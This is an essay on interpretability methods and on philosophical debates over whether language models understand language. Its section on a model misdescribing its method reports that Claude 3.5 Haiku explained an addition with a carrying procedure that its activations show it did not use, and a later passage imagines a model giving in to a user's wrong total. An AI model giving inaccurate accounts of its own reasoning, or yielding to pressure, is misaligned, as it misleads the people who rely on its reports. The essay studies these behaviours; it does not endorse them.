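Suppose one probe scores 97% on real parts of speech and 93% on randomly assigned ones, while another scores 96% and 70%. The first is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is only 4 points, against 26 for the second. The first probe can memorise even random labels, so its 97% is poor evidence about the model. In ELMo, an early language model, Hewitt and Liang found that probes of the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes of the second, but were much less selective.

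Control tasks reveal when a probe memorises labels, but they can miss a probe that computes the answer itself. If each of the 100 pairs of units digits gets a random label, the probe that adds h₁ and h₂ can't learn the labels, because it has only two weights and a constant. Its selectivity is therefore high, even though the probe itself does the adding. Testing the same probe on the bare digits would reveal this, because it would do just as well before any network had processed them.

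### Othello from the inside

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). It received no rules and never saw a board, but it learned to suggest legal moves. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums, got more than 20% of squares wrong, while probes with an extra layer got about 2% wrong. The extra layer made it harder to tell how much of the board was represented in the network and how much the probe had worked out, although the same kind of probe did far worse on a network with random weights.

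Li and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the network. They altered its activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average difference from about 2.7 moves per position to about 0.1. It also worked for boards that can't arise in legal play. No training game contained those positions, so the network can't have been recalling moves that followed them. The result also makes it hard to argue that the network didn't use the information about the board.

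Linear probes had failed because of how the researchers labelled the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed later in 2023 that the network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Linear probes work when the squares are labelled this way, and *From Tokens to States* (2026) gives their accuracy as over 99%.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter. Write colour as +1 for black and −1 for white, turn as +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, and owner as +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Then

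colour = turn × owner

A disc's colour depends on the product of turn and owner, which a weighted sum of the two can't reproduce. A disc is black if it is mine and I am playing Black, or if it is yours and you are playing Black. The extra layer in the first probes could do this multiplication, so those probes were partly converting the network's categories, mine and yours, into the researchers' categories, black and white. A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong categories. With the right categories, Nanda and colleagues could also change how the network represented a square by adding a single direction to the activations, a much simpler edit than the one in the original study.

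These experiments establish that the network uses information about the board, but not how it works out the board from the moves. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule might be that if someone has just played on a particular square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied, the disc in between changes sides. Enough such rules can give an accurate board without any general procedure for turning discs over. This fits the inductive bias probe, in which networks trained on Othello didn't readily use the whole board to learn something new.

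Editing the network's representation of a square changes the moves it suggests whether the network computed the square's state by a general procedure or by local rules, so the edit can't distinguish the two. Testing the network on unusual positions could, because local rules should fail on positions outside the patterns they cover.

### Possible, impossible and inconceivable

Language models raise the further problem that nobody can list all the states of the world they describe. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of whether models distinguish probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, chilling it with fire is impossible, and chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable.

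The probabilities a model gives to sentences are an imperfect measure of this distinction because they also depend on many other things, such as how common the words are. How likely an event is also doesn't capture all of the distinction. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) found that people tell impossible events from inconceivable ones but rate both as having almost no chance of happening.

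Lepori and colleagues therefore looked at activations in 11 models. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in category, recorded the activations at the final full stop, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences:

v = average of [h(probable sentence) − h(impossible sentence)]

To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations pointed further in the direction v. Besides v, they fitted only the choice of layer, so this method is much less able than an ordinary probe to learn the task by itself. They also tested the directions on other researchers' sentences, some of which used the same words in both versions, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".

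In the five models with at least 2 billion weights, the directions classified these sentences at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. They were less reliable in the smaller models, where they were worse than probability at telling probable events from inconceivable ones. Judging the larger models by probabilities alone would have underestimated what their activations distinguish.

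The researchers also used the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. The table shows some of their examples, with estimates from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google.

| "Someone is about to…" | People who called it possible | Estimate from activations | Estimate from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
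| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The estimates from activations had an advantage because they combined three measurements per sentence, while those from probability used only one. But estimates from three random directions, or from the three directions along which activations vary most, did worse, so the number of measurements doesn't explain the result.

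The direction that separates impossible from inconceivable events is harder to interpret. Every inconceivable sentence used to find it put something abstract where a physical object belonged, as in baking a cake inside a sigh. None of the other datasets the researchers tested their directions on contained both impossible and inconceivable events. The direction also correlated with how easy a sentence is to picture and whether it mentions physical objects, so it may track concreteness instead of conceivability. There is still little evidence that models use any of these directions, and Lepori and colleagues describe their own interventions as preliminary.

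### Replacing activations with a formula

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a much more complete description of what activations contain. If a model stored a sentence only as the sum of its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look identical. Their formula therefore ties each word to a role, such as subject or object:

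h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and each r is a list that stands for a role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. W and b transform the total and are the same for every input. The researchers chose the roles and fitted the lists, W, and b to the model's activations.

They tried this on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. At every layer, they replaced the activations for the varying part of the input with the formula's output and let the model answer. Accuracy fell most on arithmetic, by an average of only 2.36 percentage points.

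This formula could have failed, although one with enough adjustable numbers might fit anything. In small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, it worked well when the roles were based on positions counted from the end of the list and badly when they were counted from the start, even though both versions had the same number of adjustable numbers. Using 729 roles based on neighbouring letters worked less well than using 21 roles that combined both ways of counting.

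McCoy and colleagues also edited parts of the activations. For the input −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the formula's term for the 3 and added its term for an 8 in the same place. This should change GPT-OSS's answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. In a grammar task, they moved a clause from the object of a sentence to the subject, so a verb in the answer had to change from singular to plural. This worked 95.8% of the time. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was about 90%. These results are good evidence that the model uses information about which word fills which role.

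One rival explanation is that the model has a separate, unrelated code for every combination, such as "cats as subject". The researchers tested this by leaving some combinations out when they fitted the formula. If the codes were unrelated, the formula could only guess at the missing ones, and for an input with three new combinations it would get which word went where right one time in six. It did much better than that on five of the six tasks, but not on arithmetic. The evidence that GPT-OSS combines numbers and positions systematically is therefore weaker than the accurate fit suggests.

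The formula describes how the model stores its input, not how it calculates the answer. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's activations are close to what multiplying words by roles would give, not that the network performs this multiplication.

### Who did what to whom

Experiments that compare models with the human brain seem to suggest the opposite. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) scanned 30 people's brains as they read 108 sentences. Many sentences shared most of their words but swapped the roles, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain activity was and how similar a model's activations were, then correlated the two sets. The table shows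 the results for the brain's language network on the 918 pairs with overlapping words.

| System compared with the brain | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Transformers | −0.045 |
| People's ratings of similarity | about 0 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 |
| Word meanings sorted by role | 0.070 |

The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar, and Fodor and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on the claim that transformers represent sentence meaning as the brain does. That is a reasonable conclusion about similarity to the brain, though even the best correlation is small. But the result doesn't show that the models fail to register who did what. People's own similarity ratings correlated with brain activity at about zero, even though people know who did what in the sentences. The best system in the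 table also relied on GPT-4 to label each word's role, so at least one transformer could identify the roles when asked.

Comparing whole patterns of activity can miss information carried by only a small part of them. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, found this in four older models. The models' activations for "the lawyer saved the author" were more like those for "the author saved the lawyer" than like those for "the author was saved by the lawyer", which means the same thing. Even so, some attention heads reliably tracked who did what.

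A high similarity score can also mislead. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise digits and pushed some of them to develop units that each specialised in one digit. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate, and a standard similarity score of about 0.96 did not distinguish them. A measure of how the units were organised did distinguish them, falling from 0.96 to 0.50. The specialised networks also did slightly worse on heavily blurred images, a behavioural difference that the ordinary test had missed.

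### When a model misdescribes its method

Researchers can also ask a model how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and to explain how it got the answer. The model answered 95 and said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

The model's activations suggested a different method from the one it described. One pathway estimated the total, while another used the final digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. Later features combined these results. For example, if the total is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to add because adding helped it predict text.

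The model's explanation is behavioural evidence, and here it would have led an observer to conclude that the model had an internal state for the carried digit. This doesn't mean that the model can't add. The units part of its method was more general than a stored answer to 36 + 59. The researchers found the same features for 6 and 9 active in text that doesn't mention addition, such as a journal reference where the model had to predict the year from the volume number.

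However, the researchers traced the pathways in a simplified copy of the model, which was built to be easier to interpret and doesn't match the original exactly. They checked descriptions of this kind by suppressing features in the original model, but report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The two accounts also predict different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, which is ten too low. A rough estimate can be wrong in either direction, so the parallel pathways should sometimes produce 105 as well as 85. Counting such errors over many sums would test the internal explanation without using the simplified copy.

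### If the mapping can be anything

To claim that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They use it to translate the activations into variables, change one variable, and translate the result back into activations. If the network then gives the answer the algorithm would give with that variable changed, this counts as evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

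Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping may be arbitrarily complex, which makes this test uninformative. For example, changing the carried digit from 0 to 1 in 42 + 31 should change the answer from 73 to 83. With no restrictions on the mapping, researchers can translate "42 + 31 with a carry" into whatever activations make the network output 83, so the prediction succeeds only because the mapping contains the answer.

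Sutter and colleagues showed this using language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. The untrained models couldn't do this, but with a sufficiently flexible mapping, they passed the intervention test for an algorithm that solves the task, with 100% accuracy on the test.

An unrestricted mapping makes success certain whether or not the network uses the algorithm, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If a test with a simple mapping succeeds 90% of the time when the network uses the algorithm and 5% of the time when it doesn't, the ratio is 18. So parsimony matters again, as a limit on the mapping rather than an assumption that networks are simple. A restricted mapping is valuable because it can fail, as McCoy and colleagues' formula did with the wrong roles. Description length also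 favours a restricted mapping. The full explanation includes both the algorithm and the mapping, so a short algorithm that needs a mapping as long as a lookup table doesn't explain much.

It is less clear how complex a mapping to allow. Many researchers allow only linear mappings, but a network might store something in a form that a linear mapping can't capture. Sutter and colleagues argue that once we allow nonlinear mappings, we have no principled way to trade a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. Testing on new inputs helps to catch a mapping that has memorised its cases, but one that has learned to do the task itself would still pass. Running the same analysis on an untrained network, as they did, should be routine. If the analysis succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is weak evidence of what that network has learned.

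Even restricted methods can give several answers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that algorithms and circuits (the parts of a network that produce a behaviour) match up many to many. Several circuits can account for one behaviour, and several algorithms can fit one circuit. This can happen through redundancy. For example, if a network contains two copies of the same adding mechanism, either is enough to produce the right answers, so someone who removes one will see no change and may wrongly conclude that the network never used it.

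Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks use the same method, which may be easier to answer than what that method is. They hand-coded six ways of checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted. They made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate, and compared their activations. On a scale where higher values mean that the networks are harder to tell apart, the average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The comparison therefore distinguished sorting from counting, which accuracy could not do. But it also allows only linear mappings between activations, so it depends on the same kind of restriction.

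### Why behaviour is still needed

Researchers judge every intervention by its effect on the output. They judged the edits to the Othello network by the moves it produced, and the edits to GPT-OSS by its answers. Without behaviour to explain, they could still find patterns in the activations, but they couldn't say what the network uses them for.

Behaviour also helps to determine what a state represents. Suppose a probe finds a state that is on when the tens column carries a 1 into the hundreds. Usually the two digits in the tens column also add up to ten or more in these cases, so the state could represent either condition. The sum 147 + 258 separates them, because its tens column carries only with the help of the 1 from the units. If the state is on for sums like this, and switching it off changes the answer from 405 to 305, it represents the carried digit. If it is always off for such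 sums and the model always answers as if the tens column had carried nothing, the state represents whether the two digits add up to ten or more, and was mislabelled. If it is off only occasionally, and the model makes the corresponding mistake only then, the state represents the carried digit but sometimes misrepresents it.

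## Could behaviour ever establish understanding?

Suppose a language model answered every question about addition as well as a good mathematics teacher. Some philosophers would take this as enough to show that the model understood addition. Others would first want to know how it produced the answers, or what connected its words to anything outside the text. They could agree about every experimental result and still disagree about the model, because they have different accounts of what understanding is. (Whether the model is conscious is a separate question.)

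### Understanding as what a system can do

Turing thought we shouldn't assume that a machine can't think just because it is a machine. In 1992 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the point by imagining a lifelong pen pal. We would have no doubt that the pen pal had a mind, and it would be arbitrary to change our view on learning that it was a machine. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) build on this argument in *Deflating Deflationism*, proposing that we should credit a system with a mind if it behaves as though it has one, unless we find a good reason not to.

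The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in saying a system has beliefs and desires if doing so lets us predict its behaviour well. *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to understanding. We never observe other people's understanding, but attributing it to them lets us predict what they will do without knowing what is happening in their brains. For example, if we think a pupil understands addition, we expect her to notice a wrong total on a receipt, even if nobody has tested her on receipts.

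The best argument for this account is that we already judge each other this way. We decide that a friend understands a joke without examining her brain.

On this account, broad and reliable behaviour is enough in principle to establish understanding, but every test covers only some of the situations that matter. Gilestro cites a Turing test in which participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. A short conversation, however, is weak evidence of how a system would behave in untested situations.

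The strongest objection to defining understanding by behaviour is Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a table of conversations. It would behave sensibly, but it doesn't seem to understand anything. Although nobody could build the table, the objection still holds, because a definition of understanding has to be correct for imaginary machines too.

### Understanding as the right inner process

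Searle imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for responding to Chinese symbols. People pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the symbols by shape, copies out the ones the rules specify, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, although he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

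The best-known objection is that Searle is only one part of the system. The whole room, including the rulebook, might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Gilestro adds that no single neuron understands anything either, so if a system could understand only when its parts did, people wouldn't understand language. This is a good reply to Searle's argument, but it doesn't establish that the room understands or which processes would be enough for understanding.

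Searle's answer was that no program would be enough for understanding, whatever it did. A more moderate view is that some kinds of information processing amount to understanding and others, such as searching a list, do not. On this view, behaviour can be strong evidence of understanding, because it can make lookup tables and defective rules very improbable. But it can't be proof, since different processes can produce the same answers.

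I think the hardest problem for the moderate view is saying which processes count without begging the question. If we choose processes because they help a system cope with new cases, then the coping seems to be what matters. If we choose them because people use them, we exclude Block's Martians for no good reason.

### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how things connect, and they look for mechanisms inside models that make such connections. They distinguish three tiers of understanding.

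Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. One example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. It reached its highest levels only when the input involved that bridge, so it didn't stand for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

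This is good evidence that the feature can control what the model writes. It is weaker evidence of how the model normally uses the feature, because ten times the maximum is far outside its usual range. A more informative test would be to switch the feature off and see whether the model fails only on questions about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz also acknowledge that researchers disagree about how reliably the method used to find this feature identifies features that belong to the model itself.

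State-of-the-world understanding, as Beckmann and Queloz call it, connects concepts to form facts. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words such as "plays" and "sport" make sports in general more likely, while the name favours basketball and suppresses the alternatives. A store of such links is more flexible than a list of sentences because it can work with many wordings. But Beckmann and Queloz also say that understanding is more than an accumulation of facts, so it is doubtful that storing a link between Jordan and basketball is enough for understanding.

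The network trained on Othello moves is a better example, because it keeps track of a whole board as the game changes. It still suggested legal moves when researchers withheld from its training data every game with a particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games. But its use of the board seemed to weaken near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then.

The highest tier is principled understanding, in which a single rule connects many facts. The example is the small network that first memorised sums modulo 113 and then learned to add by the clock algorithm. Beckmann and Queloz argue that it meets most of the conditions philosophers set for understanding an explanation, since it replaced separate answers with one procedure that also works for new sums. I think this goes too far, because the network can't use its procedure to tell the time, or add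 modulo 12 without further training. It has a general method for one kind of sum, which is less than most people mean by understanding modular addition.

Beckmann and Queloz accept part of this criticism. They compare the network's fixed skill with the ability to find a new principle while solving a problem. They say the second is harder for language models and cite the ARC puzzles as evidence, though the strongest models of 2026 do much better on these.

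### A mixture of mechanisms

A model that has one of these mechanisms may not rely on it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of memorised answers, rough heuristics and more general procedures, working at the same time. In one study, researchers found a circuit that correctly followed the logical form of an argument. The models were still less likely to accept a valid argument concluding that some apples are institutions than one concluding that all apples are fruits, because mechanisms that responded to the content overwhelmed the circuit.

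Merullo and colleagues found that some of these mechanisms can be separated. When they removed the parts of a model that matter only for a few particular inputs, the model became much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically.

People use heuristics too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They conclude that even broad success can't reveal whether a model is using a unifying principle or many heuristics. This is true if the principle and the heuristics give the same answers on everything researchers test. But the argument about apples separated logical form from plausibility, and the models' answers showed that content was affecting them. Behaviour can reveal a mixture of methods when researchers choose cases where those methods give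 different answers, although researchers can never be sure they have found all such cases.

### Words and the world

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which replies usually follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. Its replies are convincing when the conversation is small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

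The story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. The prediction is that a system that has learned only from text will fail when it has to deal with something new. This prediction looks much weaker now that chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, which they can do partly because they have learned from far more text than two islanders could write. The claim about meaning is that even an octopus that always gave good advice would not know what its words were about. Better advice can't refute this claim, because the claim concerns the connection between the octopus and the world.

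Harnad gives the best argument for the claim. A dictionary defines words only with other words, so someone who understood none of them could follow the definitions forever without learning what any word refers to. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys the main replies.

One reply is that a model can borrow the connection between words and things from people. According to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a word can refer to something because of a chain of use that leads back to the people who first named it. Someone today can refer to Aristotle without having met him, even if their beliefs about him are false. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words could refer to things in the same way, because its training text came from people whose words did. Kripke thought that each speaker must intend to use a name as earlier speakers did, and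 it is unclear whether models have intentions. Some philosophers therefore drop this requirement, while others argue that a model's design can take the place of an intention.

Even if this reply succeeds, it explains only how the words refer. A photocopy of a letter about bears is also about bears, even though the photocopier doesn't understand the letter. Defenders of models therefore need a further argument to show that a model understands the meaningful words it produces.

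Another reply is that meaning comes mainly from how concepts relate to each other. Piantadosi and Hill point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. We understand the phrase because we know how it relates to energy, motion and work, and text contains a lot of information about these relations. This reply is the strongest objection to the octopus argument because it explains how a system could learn some meanings without perceiving anything. It is less convincing for words such as "red". Millière and Buckner also note that the theory behind this reply originally included links to perception and action, and that learning which words occur together may not be the same as learning what follows from what.

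If understanding requires a connection to the world, text behaviour alone can't establish it. Two systems could send identical messages even if only one had ever received pictures of coconuts. To tell them apart, researchers would have to examine how each system was trained and what it is connected to, or test something other than text, such as whether a robot the system controls can fetch a coconut. The argument therefore applies less clearly to models that also learn from images.

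### Do fragile answers count against understanding?

Grzankowski and colleagues reply to two common arguments against crediting language models with mental states. One is that the models' success is too fragile. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon refuses to operate, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the story said the mother had died.

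Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a mistake people make. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's, but nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. It is also hard to decide which differences from people matter. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but a system that felt no discomfort might still have beliefs.

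These replies don't refute Grzankowski and colleagues' version of the argument, which concludes only that failures should make us less confident that the model has the ability. People's mistake about Moses should affect how much weight we give the riddle, but the riddle still deserves some.

### Does training on text rule understanding out?

The other argument appeals to how developers train the models. One version is the argument from Ockham's razor discussed earlier, that training on prediction explains the models' behaviour without reasoning or belief. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that both explanations may be true. We can explain why someone opened an umbrella by the activity of her nerve cells or by her belief that it was raining, and most people don't think the first explanation refutes the second. Predicting text can also require other abilities. To predict what follows "2 + 2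 =", for example, a model has to get the sum right, by whatever method.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because developers trained a model to predict words, it does nothing more than that. Among other things, this inference ignores later training with other goals. Training on prediction would also explain any output equally well, so it doesn't tell us which questions a model will get wrong.

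In another version of the argument, the way a model was trained makes understanding impossible. Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that models can't have any picture of a reader's state of mind, because their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent what people think because this helps it predict what they write, or because developers later fine-tune it on people's preferences. This reply shows only that training doesn't rule out such representations, so researchers would still have to find them.

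### From belief to understanding

Grzankowski and colleagues make a modest case that language models have some mental states. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, to believe that it is raining is to have an internal state that means "it is raining" and that affects behaviour in the way beliefs do. A system could meet these conditions without a rich mental life, so they call belief undemanding. They also give some weight to how readily people describe models as believing and wanting things.

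One objection is that Fodor's account may be wrong about human belief, and if we decide to call any state that meets his conditions a "belief", it is trivial that models can have beliefs. One reply is that the conditions pick out a real kind of mental state even if human belief involves more. This is reasonable, but the claim that models have beliefs then depends on internal evidence, because the conditions concern an internal state and its effects. People's readiness to describe models as having beliefs adds little evidence, since people also confided in Weizenbaum's simple program.

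The case for belief doesn't automatically extend to understanding. Someone can believe that E = mc² because a teacher told her, and have no idea what follows from it.

### What would change a sceptic's mind?

Researchers remain divided over whether language models can understand language. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer's review of the dispute, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), cites a survey of 480 language researchers, 51% of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense. The survey is now four years old, so its percentages may no longer hold. Mitchell and Krakauer took neither side, but suggested that models might have a different kind of understanding from ours, and that each kind might suit different problems.

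The philosopher Luciano Floridi is more sceptical. In 2023 he described language models as having agency without intelligence, and in a 2025 paper he and two colleagues argued that models get around the problem of connecting symbols to the world without solving it. As Gilestro reconstructs the 2023 argument, intelligence requires processing meanings, and language models process only the form of text, so they are not intelligent. Gilestro objects that Floridi never says what evidence would show that a model processes meanings, so no experiment could refute the conclusion.

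If we replace "intelligence" with "understanding", the first step is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the second. Floridi could defend that step by explaining what processing meanings would involve. If he meant a connection to perception and action, evidence could count for or against his view, though not evidence from text alone.

Gilestro asks sceptics to imagine that models keep improving and to say at what point they would stop calling the results mimicry. Their criterion must be testable, it must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal, and they must state it before the results come in.

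The second condition needs care because, as "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argued, an exam that is good evidence about students may be poor evidence about models. So a sceptic who asks for further tests of a model is not necessarily applying a double standard.

### Combining behaviour with internal evidence

Gilestro also proposes a version of Turing's test that takes account of what researchers find inside a system. Let U be the hypothesis that the system understands (Gilestro writes about intelligence), B the evidence from its behaviour, and M the evidence about its mechanism. In one passage he treats M as part of the starting point for judging B, and in another he treats the two as evidence to weigh together. Both descriptions fit the formula

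P(U | B, M) ∝ P(B | U, M) × P(M | U) × P(U)

provided that we judge the behaviour in the light of what we already know about the mechanism. Suppose the odds that a model uses a general procedure for adding start at 1 to 9. Internal evidence that is six times as probable if it does would raise them to 2 to 3. A right answer to a new sum, worth 19 to 1 by itself, would then raise them to about 13 to 1. But if the internal evidence had already allowed researchers to predict that answer, it would add almost nothing, and multiplying by 19 would count the same evidence twice.

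We can't use the formula to choose between accounts of understanding, because we have to know what U means before we can estimate the probabilities. If U means that the system has certain abilities, internal evidence matters because it helps us predict behaviour in untested cases. If U requires the right inner process, behaviour matters because it helps us identify that process. If U requires a connection to the world that makes no difference to the text, text behaviour doesn't change the odds.

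Gilestro asks us to imagine that a language model with no known history had arrived on an alien probe. He suspects that many people would think it more likely to be intelligent than a model built on Earth with the same behaviour and internal activity. He accepts that a system's history is evidence, and it could justify part of this difference. If we know that a model learned from billions of human explanations, copying is a plausible reason why it explains things well. This inference from the model's training should count for less as researchers learn more about how it produces its explanations.

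### What would change a believer's mind?

People who say that a model understands should state in advance what would count against that claim. Gilestro suggests asking which failures should lower our estimate of a system's abilities. Someone who claims that a model understands addition might agree to tests that would also be fair for a pupil. They might withdraw the claim if the model often failed on twenty-digit sums when it had room to write out every step, or if it regularly accepted a wrong total because a user insisted on it.

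What each side should name depends on what it means by understanding.

| Understanding requires | Evidence that should move a sceptic | Evidence that should move a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable ability | Success on new and varied problems that known shortcuts get wrong | Failures on unfamiliar versions that no extra demand of the test explains |
| The right inner process | A mechanism of a kind named in advance, on which the answers depend | Unchanged answers when researchers remove the mechanism and any backups |
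| A connection to the world | Internal states that track objects and guide action on them | States that respond to the word for an object but not to the object |

A failure may be a reason to narrow a claim instead of abandoning it, for example from addition in general to sums of up to ten digits. But someone who narrows the claim after each failure and still says that the model understands addition is changing the criteria for understanding just as much as a sceptic who invents a harder test after each success.
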